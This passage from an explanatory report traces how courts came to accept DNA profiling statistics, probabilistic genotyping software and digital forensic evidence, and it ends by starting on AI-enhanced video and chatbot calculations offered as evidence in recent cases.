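The judge also proposed a procedure for later cases. The party offering DNA evidence should give early notice, hand over its films and records, and show that the laboratory did the work properly. The opponent would then have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the court should exclude the results. Kaye notes that only a minority of courts added the third question to Frye, while others left laboratory mistakes for the jury to weigh. The 2000 amendment to Rule 702 required federal judges to consider a similar question. In November 1989 the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled much as the Castro court had, accepting the science of profiling but holding Cellmark's results inadmissible because the company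 had not met proper laboratory standards.

### How rare is a match?

Laboratories calculated how rare a DNA profile was by multiplying allele frequencies, a method statisticians call the product rule. Suppose a stain has two different alleles at one locus, with population frequencies of 0.05 and 0.08. A person could inherit either allele from the mother and the other from the father, so the expected share of people with this pair is 2 × 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.008, or 1 in 125. If the stain also has two different alleles with these same frequencies at each of three more loci, the expected share of people with the full profile is 0.008 to the fourth power, which is about 4 in a billion, or 1 in 244 million.

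The rule works only if the alleles are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change the chance of having another. In December 1991 the population geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl argued in *Science* that they might not be. The databases pooled people into broad groups such as "Caucasian", but the ancestors of white Americans came from many countries and had often married others of the same origin, so allele frequencies could differ between those subgroups.

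For example, suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size that never intermarry, and an allele has a frequency of 0.20 in the first and zero in the second. The pooled frequency is 0.10, so the product rule predicts that 1% of people have two copies. The true figure is 2%, twice the prediction, because 4% of the first group have two copies and nobody in the second does. This error comes from a single locus, and it can grow with each locus added. If the suspect and the other likely suspects all come from the first group, the relevant figure is 4%, four times the prediction.

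Ranajit Chakraborty and Kenneth Kidd replied in the same issue. They accepted that subgroups exist but thought the differences between them were far too small to mislead a jury, because most genetic variation occurs among individuals within a group. Real subgroups do not differ as sharply as the two in the example. But neither side had measured the forensic loci in enough subgroups to end the argument.

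In states that followed Frye, the disagreement alone could keep the evidence out. Massachusetts's highest court had excluded DNA evidence over the statistics early in 1991. A California appeal court did the same in *People v. Barney* (1992), and courts in New Hampshire, New Mexico and Arizona also ruled against the evidence. Thompson lists ten appellate decisions that held DNA evidence inadmissible by the summer of 1993, eight of them from 1992 or 1993. He also lists two British trial courts that excluded it late in 1992.

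Thompson describes two rival explanations for this. Supporters of the tests blamed a few scientists who earned large fees from exaggerated criticism, and thought *Frye* let a handful of dissenters delay a sound technique. Critics blamed laboratories that had taken a method from medical research to court without checking it on crime samples. A medical analyst can draw more blood when a result is unclear, but a crime stain may allow only one attempt. The *Castro* hearing supports the critics on laboratory practice, though later evidence favoured the supporters on the statistics.

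### The ceiling principle and its fate

The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, had appointed a committee on DNA evidence in 1990. In its April 1992 report, the committee endorsed profiling but called for better laboratory standards. It tried to get around the statistical dispute with a "ceiling principle". Laboratories would sample 100 people from each of 15 to 20 fairly uniform populations. For each allele, they would use the highest frequency found in any of those populations, or 0.05 if that was higher. Until those samples existed, they would use a provisional version with a floor of 0.10.

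In the four-locus example, the provisional floor raises both 0.05 and 0.08 to 0.10. The share at each locus becomes 2 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.02, and the fourth power of that is 1 person in 6.25 million. The profile appears about 39 times more common than under the product rule. The committee wanted a figure that nobody could call unfair to the defendant.

The compromise made matters worse at first. Geneticists attacked the floors as arbitrary because the committee had not derived them from any model of how populations differ. Courts applying Frye now had a report in which the country's leading scientific body declined to use the ordinary method. Kaye observes that this seemed to undermine the claim that scientists accepted it. Some judges looked for the most cautious figure available. In *People v. Shi Fu Huang* (1989), a New York County Court judge had already admitted DNA evidence on condition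 that the prosecution use the lowest figure proposed. Massachusetts's highest court accepted the ceiling figure in 1994.

In October 1994 Lander, whose testimony had helped defeat the match in *Castro*, and Bruce Budowle, a leading FBI scientist, wrote in *Nature* that the dispute was over. According to BioWorld, they argued that even the ceiling principle left odds of 6.25 million to one at four loci and more than 15 billion to one at six. They saw no practical difference between odds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million when other evidence had already identified the suspect. That argument is weaker when police find the suspect by searching a database, because there may be little other evidence.

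Congress passed the DNA Identification Act in the same year. It authorised the FBI's national index of profiles and set up a board to recommend quality standards, including regular tests of analysts' proficiency. The Act responded to the kind of laboratory failings that *Castro* had exposed, but it set no rule for when courts should admit a profile.

A second council committee reported in 1996. By then researchers had collected frequencies from many populations, and the committee concluded that the product rule was generally sound and the ceiling principle unnecessary. For groups whose members tend to marry each other, it recommended a correction. If a person has two copies of an allele with frequency p, the expected share of such people is

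p² + p(1 − p)θ

instead of p². The symbol θ (theta) measures how far subgroups differ from one another, and the committee suggested 0.01 for the general American population and 0.03 for some small, isolated groups. With p = 0.1 and θ = 0.03 the formula gives 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.03, or 0.0127. The profile is 27% more common at that locus than the product rule predicts. If all four loci were like this, the overall figure would change from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 38 million.

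In the earlier example of two groups that never intermarry, θ would have to be about 0.11 to give the right answer, more than ten times the committee's value for the United States. The effect Lewontin and Hartl had identified was real but proved to be small. For a pair of different alleles with frequencies p and q, the committee kept 2pq, because marriage within groups usually makes such pairs slightly rarer than the product rule predicts.

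The new correction applied only where the laboratory could be sure that the person had two copies. On the older films, a single band might mean that a second had not shown up, as the defence had argued in *Castro*. The committee therefore recommended using 2p for a single band if a court wanted an upper limit. For p = 0.1, that gives 0.2 instead of 0.01.

Courts almost always went back to accepting the statistics. California's Supreme Court approved the unmodified product rule in *People v. Soto* (1999), ending the line of cases that began with *Barney*.

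The statistical dispute had drawn attention away from the chance of laboratory error. If a laboratory wrongly declares a match once in 1,000 tests, an innocent person's risk of a false match is about 1 in 1,000, and it hardly matters whether the profile occurs in one person in 6 million or one in 244 million. The 1992 committee wanted juries to hear each laboratory's error rate. The 1996 committee disagreed, partly because past errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of a laboratory that has corrected them, and recommended saving part of the sample so that someone else could repeat the test.

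English courts concentrated on how witnesses explained the figure. In *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal warned against the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of assuming that if one person in a million has a profile, a man who matches has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. The court pointed out that about 26 men in the United Kingdom would share that profile, so the jury would need other evidence to decide which of them was guilty. In a different Adams case that year, the same court ordered a retrial after an expert had taught jurors to combine the DNA with the other evidence using Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence. The judges thought this would draw jurors into calculations that were not their job.

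### Tiny samples and more than one person

By the time courts had settled the statistics, laboratories were replacing the testing method. The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times, so laboratories can test much smaller samples. Analysts chose to test short repeated sequences, which survive better in old or damaged stains, and began reading them as peaks on a chart instead of bands on a film. Kaye describes courts' acceptance of PCR as practically unanimous. The change also produced a kind of evidence that the 1990s rulings had not considered.

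In the mid-1980s a laboratory needed a stain about the size of an American quarter. Today it can get a profile from the few skin cells left on a door handle, according to *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Samples that small often contain DNA from several people. When a laboratory copies so little DNA, random effects can make an allele disappear or give it a misleadingly small peak. Profiling of tiny samples had its first big courtroom setback in December 2007, when a judge in Northern Ireland acquitted Sean Hoey of the Omagh bombing and criticised the method. Two years later, in *R v Reed*, the English Court of Appeal accepted it for samples above a threshold of 100 to 200 picograms (trillionths of a gram).

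Mixtures weaken a match even when every peak is clear. Suppose four alleles appear at one locus, each with a frequency of 0.10, and two people left the sample. The suspect has two of the four. If he was one of the contributors, the other person must have had the remaining two, which has a probability of 0.02. If two strangers left the sample, the probability that they had exactly these four alleles between them is 24 × 0.1⁴, or 0.0024. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the findings are if the suspect contributed than if he did not, is the first figure divided by the second, or about 8. If the sample had contained only his DNA, the ratio would have been 50.

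For years analysts interpreted DNA mixtures mostly by judgment. In 2013 NIST sent 108 laboratories a mixture from an imaginary bank robbery and the profiles of three suspects, one of whose DNA was not in it. Seventy-four laboratories reported that his DNA was in the mixture.

Probabilistic genotyping programs, which estimate how well different combinations of people would explain a mixture, replace part of that judgment with calculation. The two best known are TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, from scientists in New Zealand and Australia. The analyst decides how many people contributed. The program then tries many combinations of possible profiles and weights each by how well it would explain the peak heights, allowing for alleles that have dropped out. If one person left far more DNA than the other, the tall peaks probably belong together, and the program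 can recover much of the strength of the evidence lost in the simple calculation above.

Different methods can give very different numbers from the same DNA. In a Pennsylvania murder trial in 2009, the FBI put the odds for DNA under the victim's fingernail at 13,000 to one, a second expert at 23 million to one, and TrueAllele's developer at 189 billion to one. The jury convicted Kevin Foley, a state trooper, and an appeal court approved the use of TrueAllele in 2012. In a New York case in 2016, STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of the defendant having contributed to a mixture, while TrueAllele gave no statistical support for including him. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done its own validation of the program, and the defendant went free.

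### What the President's advisers accepted

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Lander co-chaired, reviewed several forensic methods. The council accepted DNA analysis for samples from one person and for simple mixtures of two. It rejected the older way of calculating statistics for complex mixtures because the result depended too heavily on the analyst's choices. It considered probabilistic genotyping promising, but found adequate evidence only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smaller contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Beyond those limits, it wanted more testing by people other than the developers.

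STRmix's developers responded in 2018 with results from 31 laboratories, covering mixtures of up to six people. The results broadened the evidence considerably, although the developers had led the study.

In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the defendant's share of the DNA was well below the council's limit. Michigan police had found a gun in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's housemate, and prosecutors charged Gissantaner, who had a felony conviction, with possessing it. The state laboratory decided that three people had left DNA on the gun and attributed 7% of it to him. STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million. The trial judge appointed two experts and then excluded the evidence because she doubted that anyone had shown the program to be reliable for so small a share. The Sixth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Michigan, reversed her in March 2021. It found that scientists had tested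 the program, published on it and measured its errors, and it left arguments about the particular sample mainly to cross-examination.

Other courts have agreed. In *People v. Davis*, a murder case that relied partly on a bloodstained shoelace, a California appeal court held that scientists generally accept STRmix, according to STRmix's own site. But challenges that focus on the sample sometimes succeed. Forensic Resources, a site for defence lawyers, describes a case where a judge excluded STRmix results because the mixture was too complex.

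New York City had developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. In 2017 defence lawyers alleged that the city's medical examiner had used unreliable methods for tiny and mixed samples in thousands of cases (Williams, *Two Genetic Forensics Techniques Draw Fire*). By then the city had switched to STRmix. In 2020 New York's highest court held that trial judges should not have admitted results from the older methods without a Frye hearing. The court wanted wider acceptance because the laboratory's own scientists had written most of the supporting research.

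### Who may read the code

The companies publish the mathematics behind their programs but treat the source code that implements it as a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, the defence asked for TrueAllele's code before a Frye hearing. Cybergenetics offered to let the defence expert look at the code on a company laptop and take notes by hand, but the defence could owe $1 million if the code leaked. The company argued that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years and was unnecessary because laboratories had tested the program on known samples.

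The appeal court ordered disclosure of the code under a protective order. The judges reasoned that a program can contain mistakes even when its published method is sound, and cited cases in which outsiders or users had found some. In 2015, STRmix's developers corrected errors that had affected 60 cases in Queensland, Australia. Some software engineers think access to the code is not enough, because a review by one defendant's expert cannot replace a full independent check of the program.

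The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, took the opposite view five years later. Pennsylvania police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identification in it. According to Reed Smith's *Third Circuit Upholds Rule 702 Admissibility of Probabilistic Genotype Evidence*, the state police laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on the gun. TrueAllele calculated that a match was 11.5 trillion times more probable than coincidence. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania admitted this result in *United States v. Anderson* (2023). Anderson pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal the DNA ruling.

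In *United States v. Anderson* (Bove, 2026), a panel of three judges upheld the ruling on 26 March 2026. FindLaw notes that the court relied on dozens of validation studies and a very low rate of false matches, especially at high ratios. The judges saw no need for the defence to have the code, because it had the algorithm and could run its own tests. They added that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device". Reed Smith's lawyers mostly approved of the decision but were uneasy about withholding the code, since a court order could have protected the company's secrets. Together, the two rulings mean that a defendant in New Jersey has a better chance of seeing the code in state court than in federal court.

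Both courts are partly right. Tests on samples of known origin measure how often a program goes wrong, however its code is written, and they are the better guide to ordinary cases. They are less likely to reveal a fault that appears only with an unusual combination of peaks and contributors, and reading the code might help find such a fault.

### Validation in the particular case

NIST published its review in December 2024, three and a half years after a draft that received 63 sets of comments. Butler and colleagues concluded that probabilistic genotyping is the best tool available for mixtures, but that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends on the model and the analyst's assumptions. They advised that anyone judging a result should have validation data from known samples as complex as the one in the case. The public data were not detailed enough for outsiders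 to make that judgment. Several laboratories offered to show the team their studies privately, but the team declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

Defence lawyers soon used the review. In *Maryland v. Williams*, a case about a fatal stabbing in 2020, the Baltimore laboratory found a mixture of DNA from three people under the victim's fingernails, in proportions of about ten to one to one. TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 419 million for a contributor who supplied 8% of the DNA. The defence argued in 2025 that the laboratory had never validated the program on that kind of mixture. According to slides from Cybergenetics, the company answered with eight published studies and 36 laboratory studies, and the judge admitted the evidence.

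Later rulings mostly went the same way. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) lists nine appellate rulings, all upholding TrueAllele, including one by the Louisiana Supreme Court in the case of Corlious Dyson. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Admissibility* adds a Connecticut trial ruling of 25 February 2026. The company counts 49 successes in 51 American challenges. It has a commercial interest in that record, and the count reflects how judges ruled, not how often the program was right.

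A likelihood ratio also does not show how the DNA got there. Butler and colleagues point out that a person can pick up someone else's DNA in a handshake and leave it on an object. In 2012 Californian police arrested Lukis Anderson for murder because his DNA was under the victim's fingernails. The laboratory had identified his DNA correctly, but he had been in hospital that night, and the same paramedics had treated both men. He spent about five months in jail.

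### The dates

The years below are counted from Jeffreys's discovery. Police and courts began using the technique almost at once, so there is no separate date for practical use.

| Step | Date | Years from 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| First admission, United States (Andrews) | 1987 | 3 |
| First approval by an American appeal court | 1988 | 4 |
| Match excluded over laboratory faults (*Castro*) | 1989 | 5 |
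| Codified standard, in a few states | 1989 | 5 |
| Settled standard, United States, for DNA from one person | About 1996 to 1999 | 12 to 15 |
| Reopening, over tiny and mixed samples | 2007 | 23 |
| First approval of mixture software by an American appeal court | 2012 | 28 |

Kaye describes the arguments over tiny samples and software as ongoing. Courts now agree fairly widely that the leading programs can be reliable, but they have not agreed on how closely a laboratory's validation samples must resemble the mixture in the case.

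Early statutes on DNA evidence settled little. Under a 1989 Minnesota law, parties no longer had to prove that DNA analysis is reliable in general. A few months later, the state's supreme court still excluded results from the laboratory Cellmark because it objected to how the laboratory had done the work.

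## Digital forensics, from the first police computer units to certified copies

Digital forensics is the recovery and interpretation of data from computers, phones and storage devices for investigations and trials. Anyone with the right equipment can make any number of exact copies of a hard drive, whereas a bloodstain may allow only one DNA test. But opening a file can alter it, a doctored copy can look just like the original, and a shared computer may hold no record of who was at the keyboard.

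In 1984 the FBI started a Magnetic Media Program, which later became its Computer Analysis and Response Team, according to an enthusiast's timeline, *The History of Computer Forensics*. By 1992, offenders were keeping records on computers often enough that Noblett (1992), in *Computer Analysis and Response Team (CART)*, urged police to learn how to collect and preserve those records. According to the timeline, the team handled more than 2,000 cases and 17 terabytes of data around 2000, and more than 6,500 cases and 782 terabytes a few years later.

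### From the seized machine to the report

The basic procedure has six steps.

1. **Seize the device.** Turning a computer on or off at the wrong moment can alter or destroy evidence, as the FBI programme's description in *Electronic Evidence Recovery* warns, so officers have to decide what to do about a running machine before they unplug it.
2. **Block writing.** A computer often writes to a drive as soon as someone connects it, for example by updating the date when a file was last opened. A write blocker sits between the two and lets through commands to read but not commands to write.
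3. **Copy the drive bit by bit.** The copy, called an image, includes the apparently empty space, where deleted files often survive until something overwrites them.
4. **Compute a hash value.** This is a short number calculated from all the data, and a matching number for the drive and the image shows that the copy is exact.
5. **Examine the image.** The examiner searches it, recovers deleted material and works out what happened when, leaving the original alone.
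6. **Report.** The report should let another examiner follow each step back to the device.

Skipping the third step can destroy evidence. In *Gates Rubber v. Bando* (1996), a Colorado trade-secrets case, one side's expert loaded a file-recovery program onto the other side's computer. This overwrote 7 to 8% of the information he might have recovered, and the court criticised him for not making an image first.

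Phones are harder to handle this way because an examiner usually has to switch one on to read it. The crudest method is to scroll through the phone and photograph the screen. *Reliability assessment of digital forensic investigations in the Norwegian police* (Stoykova, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) points out that this captures only what the phone displays and probably changes some of its data.

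### What a hash value can show

A toy version shows how hashing works. Suppose a file contains only the figure 4025, a sum of money. The calculation starts from zero and takes the digits in order. For each one, it multiplies the running total by 7, adds the digit, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The totals are 4, 28, 4 and 33, so the hash value is 33. If someone swaps the last two digits to make 4052, the totals are 4, 28, 7 and 51. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 51 instead of 33 and knows the file has changed, without comparing the two versions.

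The toy function is easy to beat because it has only 97 possible results. A forger who wanted a larger sum could write 9071, which also gives 33. Real hash functions make this impractical. SHA-256, a common one, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and nobody knows how to work backwards to a file with a chosen value. MD5, an older function, is weaker, and in 2004 researchers constructed two different files with the same MD5 value. That is much easier than altering an existing file without changing its value, so MD5 still catches accidental damage and ordinary tampering with an image. It offers less protection against someone who prepared both files in advance.

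A matching hash shows only that the data have not changed since someone first computed the value. If the figure 4025 came from a shared office computer, the hash cannot show whether anybody owed that sum, which employee typed it, or whether someone altered it the day before the police arrived. A fabricated video can also have a matching hash, so finding out where it came from takes other checks.

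### Standards written outside the courts

Directors of American federal crime laboratories set up the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) in 1998. It is now a non-profit corporation with about 90 members, according to SWGDE, and publishes guidance on most parts of digital forensics. Around 2000, NIST began testing forensic software by running it on data with known contents. Examiners, judges and lawyers use the results to check whether a tool meets a basic level of performance, according to *Put Your Lab's Existing Tools And Processes To Work*, an article on the trade site Forensic Focus.

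By 2022 NIST had tested more than 250 widely used tools, and most worked with only minor anomalies. But *Digital Investigation Techniques*, NIST's scientific review of the field (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022), notes that nobody can test every combination of tool, computer and type of evidence. Software also changes constantly, and an update can alter what a stored record means.

These errors fit badly with the *Daubert* factor concerning a method's error rate. A laboratory that sometimes mixes up samples makes errors more or less at random, so a rate is informative. A program that misreads one type of file will misread it every time and may never go wrong on others, so its average error rate is a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular phone. Lyle and colleagues therefore recommend analysing where errors could arise and how examiners guard against them, and SWGDE's *Establishing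 Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* likewise calls statistical error rates potentially misleading in this field. The point is technically sound, but it leaves a judge without a simple number to rely on.

International bodies followed with ISO/IEC 27037 in 2012, a guideline on identifying, collecting, copying and preserving digital evidence. *Educating judges, prosecutors and lawyers in the use of digital forensic experts* (Henseler, 2018) describes how the Dutch board that registers court experts decided in 2014 to set standards for digital forensics. England and Wales went further with the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, which gave legal force to the regulator's code of practice. The code took effect in October 2023. It sets quality requirements for laboratories that examine computers and phones for criminal cases, normally including accreditation, in which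 an outside body inspects and approves their procedures. A court may take a breach of the code into account, but a breach does not automatically make the evidence inadmissible.

An American study raises doubts about relying on accreditation. The *Report of the Digital Evidence Task Group Quality Study* (2022), by a group from OSAC, the body that coordinates American forensic standards, drew on interviews with 17 laboratory staff and 14 people who use their work, mostly prosecutors. It concluded that accreditation was not making reports more accurate, timely or clear as intended, and that some requirements slowed the work. Many laboratories tested their tools only minimally. The report recommended a quality system designed for digital work instead of one borrowed from other laboratory sciences. The interviews cannot measure accuracy, and every laboratory interviewee believed their own reports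 were accurate.

### Early distrust, then a checklist

American judges were at first much more suspicious of the internet than of computers. Teddy St. Clair sued over an injury on a boat and tried to prove who owned it with a printout from the Coast Guard's online database. In *St. Clair v. Johnny's Oyster & Shrimp, Inc.* (1999), Judge Samuel Kent of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas called this "voodoo information". He thought anyone could put anything on the internet and hackers could change any site. He held that St. Clair could not overcome a presumption that what he had found there was untrustworthy, but refused to dismiss the case and gave him time to find paper records. Kent's objection was far too broad, since it treated a government register like an anonymous posting. Courts still cited the decision for years, and vLex, a legal database, lists a 2010 Maryland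 appeal decision among those citing it.

Judges accepted copies of hard drives much more readily. In *State v. Cook* (2002), an Ohio man convicted over child sexual abuse images argued that the prosecution had not shown that the copy of his drive was reliable. A detective had made it with EnCase, a commercial imaging program. The appeal court accepted the image as an authentic copy, based on testimony about how the software worked and how the police had used it. Texas appeal courts then treated EnCase as a scientific technique that had to be reliable. One approved it in 2004, and in 2006 another took judicial notice of its reliability, much as Pennsylvania's chief justice had done for photography.

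Lawyers had meanwhile grown careless about ordinary electronic documents. In *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance* (2007), the owners of a yacht struck by lightning disagreed with their insurer about whether an arbitrator had limited the payment for damage to the hull. Each side asked for judgment without a trial and attached emails, but neither offered proof that the emails were genuine. Paul Grimm, a federal magistrate judge in Maryland, denied both motions and wrote a very long opinion on how to get electronic evidence admitted. K&L Gates' *Lorraine v. Markel Am. Ins. Co* (2007), a law firm's digest, calls the case "seminal". Grimm set out five questions, which an email from an insurance clerk promising full payment can illustrate.

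1. Is it relevant? The promise must make some disputed fact more or less likely.
2. Is it authentic? The person who received it can testify, or the address, the contents, the hidden data about its sending or a hash value may be enough.
3. Is it hearsay, and if so, does an exception apply? A company's employee usually speaks for the company on matters within the job, so the clerk's email would probably get in against the insurer.
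4. Is it an original or an acceptable duplicate? An accurate printout counts as an original.
5. Does the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value as proof?

All five tests came from rules that had applied since 1975. Grimm's opinion became influential because it showed lawyers how to apply the tests to emails, websites, chat messages and digital photographs.

### Whose page is it?

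A hash cannot show who wrote a post, which became an issue when prosecutors began offering printouts of social media pages as evidence. Antoine Griffin stood trial twice for a shooting in a Maryland bar. At the second trial, a witness changed his account and said that Griffin's girlfriend had threatened him before the first trial. To support this, prosecutors offered a page from MySpace, then a popular social network, with the message "snitches get stitches". The profile used a nickname but showed a photograph of the couple and gave the girlfriend's birthday and home town. She testified for the prosecution, but nobody asked her whether the page was hers.

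In *Griffin v. State* (2011), Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial because prosecutors had not adequately shown that a MySpace profile belonged to the defendant's girlfriend. Somebody else could have set up the profile or used her account, and other people knew the personal details on it. The court suggested that prosecutors could authenticate a profile by asking the supposed author, searching that person's computer, or obtaining records from the network. Two judges dissented because they thought a reasonable juror could have found that the page was hers, which is all that Rule 901 normally requires.

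Texas's highest criminal court took the dissenters' approach in *Tienda v. State* (2012). Ronnie Tienda was accused of a murder on a Dallas road, and the victim's sister found three MySpace profiles that seemed to be his. They included his nickname, email addresses based on his name, photographs of his tattoos, and remarks about the shooting and the electronic ankle monitor he wore while awaiting trial. The court agreed that someone might have forged all this, but left it to the jury to decide whether that had happened.

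The Maryland judges in *Griffin* were warier of fake accounts than the Texas judges in *Tienda*, but the evidence also differed. The *Tienda* profiles held many more details that a stranger would have struggled to collect, and the prosecution had account records from MySpace. The Texas court might well have doubted a single page like the one in *Griffin*, although lawyers often present the two cases as rival rules.

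The courts converged within a few years without a special rule for social media. Delaware's supreme court chose the Texas approach in 2014. That year, the federal appeal court in New York applied the ordinary test and rejected a page from a Russian social network because nothing beyond its contents tied it to the defendant. In *Sublet v. State* (2015), Maryland's highest court also adopted the reasonable-juror test. It kept out a Facebook page whose supposed owner said other people had her password, but allowed messages from accounts that other evidence linked to the defendants. Most disputes since then have been about whether the evidence linking a person to an account is strong enough.

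### Certificates in place of witnesses

Even when nobody doubted a copy, the party offering it often had to bring a technician to court to testify that the hash values matched. The federal rules committee found that opponents usually conceded authenticity or did not contest it, sometimes after the witness had already travelled. In August 2015 the committee published two amendments for comment, which took effect on 1 December 2017. Both make certain electronic evidence self-authenticating, meaning that a signed certificate can establish authenticity without a live witness.

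Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. For example, an employer may claim that a departing engineer copied designs to a memory stick. Windows automatically records the devices plugged into a computer, and an examiner can certify how it does so and what it recorded. The certificate must meet the same test of accuracy that Rule 901(b)(9) sets for live testimony.

Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The certificate must show that the copy went through "a process of digital identification". Usually a qualified person states that they computed the copy's hash value and that it matched the original's. The committee left the wording open so that better techniques could replace hashing.

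Under either rule, the certificate must contain what a witness would have had to say in court, so a bare statement that the data are authentic is not enough. The party offering the evidence must also give the other side written notice before the trial or hearing, and let it inspect the evidence and the certificate in time to challenge them. Some judges reject certificates with too little detail, as they did for the encrypted-message spreadsheets and the delivery truck's tracking data.

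A valid certificate leaves most of the serious disputes open. The committee's notes give the example of a certified printout of a web page in a defamation case, where the defendant can still argue that someone else posted the statement. A certified spreadsheet may contain wrong figures, because the certificate proves only that the sheet came from the computer. Parties can still object on grounds of relevance or hearsay, and a criminal defendant can still invoke the constitutional right to confront witnesses.

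### How reliable are the examiners?

In a review NIST published in November 2022, Lyle and colleagues concluded that digital forensics rests on a firm foundation in computer science. They warned that recovered deleted files can have gaps or combine unrelated material, and that two examiners may find different parts of the relevant evidence. They did not assess whether examiners use the techniques properly, which is a large omission because at least 11,000 American organisations do this work, compared with about 400 crime laboratories.

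In 2021, Nina Sunde, a Norwegian police researcher, and the psychologist Itiel Dror gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same file of data from a work computer and told them that someone was suspected of leaking confidential information. Some also read that the suspect had confessed, some read about a pay dispute that hinted at a motive, and some read material pointing to innocence. A control group got no extra information. The file held 11 traces chosen in advance, none of them complex. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that nobody found all 11 and that about a quarter found four or fewer.

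The background story also affected what the examiners found. Those who read about innocence found the fewest traces, and those who read about the pay dispute found the most. Those who read about a confession found about as many as the control group, so the results don't support a simple rule that stronger hints of guilt produce more evidence. More worryingly, examiners who had read the same story were inconsistent with one another. The best agreement score for any group was 0.51, on a scale where 0.8 indicates strong agreement and anything under 0.667 is inadequate. This was one mock case, though, and an examiner who misses a trace in an experiment might find it in a real investigation, with more time and a colleague's help.

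Examiners did better on routine work in NIST's own test. In *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners*, Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues (2022) asked 24 multiple-choice questions about a phone from a mock homicide and 24 about a hard drive from a mock theft of company secrets. The 77 people who finished the phone test averaged 19 correct answers, and the 102 who finished the drive test averaged about 18.5. Nobody got everything right. Only about a fifth of those who registered sent in answers, which Guttman and colleagues considered too few for firm conclusions.

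All 102 examiners gave the correct hash value for the drive, but 56 wrongly answered a question about documents from a Korean word processor. Most commercial tools mistook a Windows component for one of these documents because it contains a pattern for recognising them. Many examiners could agree and still be wrong because their software shared this fault, and a second examiner using the same tool would not have caught the error.

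Police reports may not contain enough detail for anyone to check a digital forensic examination. Stoykova and colleagues examined 124 police reports on 187 devices from 21 Norwegian homicide and sexual assault cases that had led to charges. The reports did not contain enough information to trace what examiners had done to each device or to link the evidence to its source, and none justified the choice of methods and tools. The evidence may still have been right, but a defence expert could not have tested it from the reports. In Norway and the United Kingdom, examiners who review a colleague's case tend to read the report without repeating the analysis.

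Errors can also enter after the laboratory has finished, and neither a hash value nor a certificate helps officers interpret the data. *A Ronin Without a Master* (2025) draws on interviews with police in England and Wales, who described officers receiving a phone's contents on a USB stick and struggling to interpret them. One called it a "data dump to people who don't understand what it means".

### The dates

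Organised police work in digital forensics began with the FBI's 1984 programme. That programme serves as the starting point because no single public demonstration launched the field. The first court admission of computer files copied by police has no reliable date, because prosecutors used files from seized computers before appeal courts wrote about how the police had copied them. The table uses a separate starting point for social media, 2003, when MySpace opened.

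| Step | Date | Years from 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal court approval of imaging software (*Cook*) | 2002 | 18 |
| Settled standard, United States, for copied drives | Mid-2000s | About 20 |
| International guideline on collecting digital evidence | 2012 | 28 |
| Settled standard, United States, for social media pages | About 2015 | 31, or 12 from 2003 |
| Codified standard, United States (Rules 902(13) and 902(14)) | 2017 | 33 |
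| Statutory forensic code, England and Wales | 2023 | 39 |

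## AI-made evidence in actual cases, 2017 to 2026

A fabricated video can have a matching hash, but this mattered less when making a convincing fake took skill and money. In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with famous actresses' faces swapped in. Within a few years, cheap software could produce pictures, speech and video of events that never happened.

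AI output reaches courts as either acknowledged AI evidence or deepfakes. Acknowledged AI evidence is output, such as a face match or a sharpened video, that everyone agrees an AI system produced and that a party offers as true. The question is whether that output is reliable. A deepfake is a fabricated image, recording or video that somebody passes off as genuine. When a deepfake is suspected, the question is authentication, meaning whether a camera or microphone recorded the event at all.

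### Sharpened video and a chatbot's sums

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, charged Joshua Puloka with killing three people outside a bar in 2021. He claimed self-defence, and his lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that a videographer had enhanced with a commercial AI program. In *State v. Puloka* (March 2024), Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version. The videographer had no forensic training and did not know what footage the developers had used to train the program. A prosecution expert testified that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so the program had calculated most of what the jurors would see.

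Washington still follows *Frye*, and the judge in *Puloka* found that forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique. He also feared a trial within the trial about a process that nobody could examine. Twenty years earlier, the Connecticut court in *Swinton* had accepted a program that sharpened the contrast of detail already in a photograph, because the witness who used it could explain it. Puloka's witness could not explain his program, which had also added detail that was not in the original.

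In *Matter of Weber* (October 2024), a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York, an expert witness estimated what the trust would have earned if the trustee had sold a property in the Bahamas and invested the money. He had used Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to check his figures, but could not remember what he had typed or explain how it reached its answers. Judge Jonathan Schopf used Copilot on three court computers to calculate what $250,000 in a particular index fund would have grown to between the end of 2004 and January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

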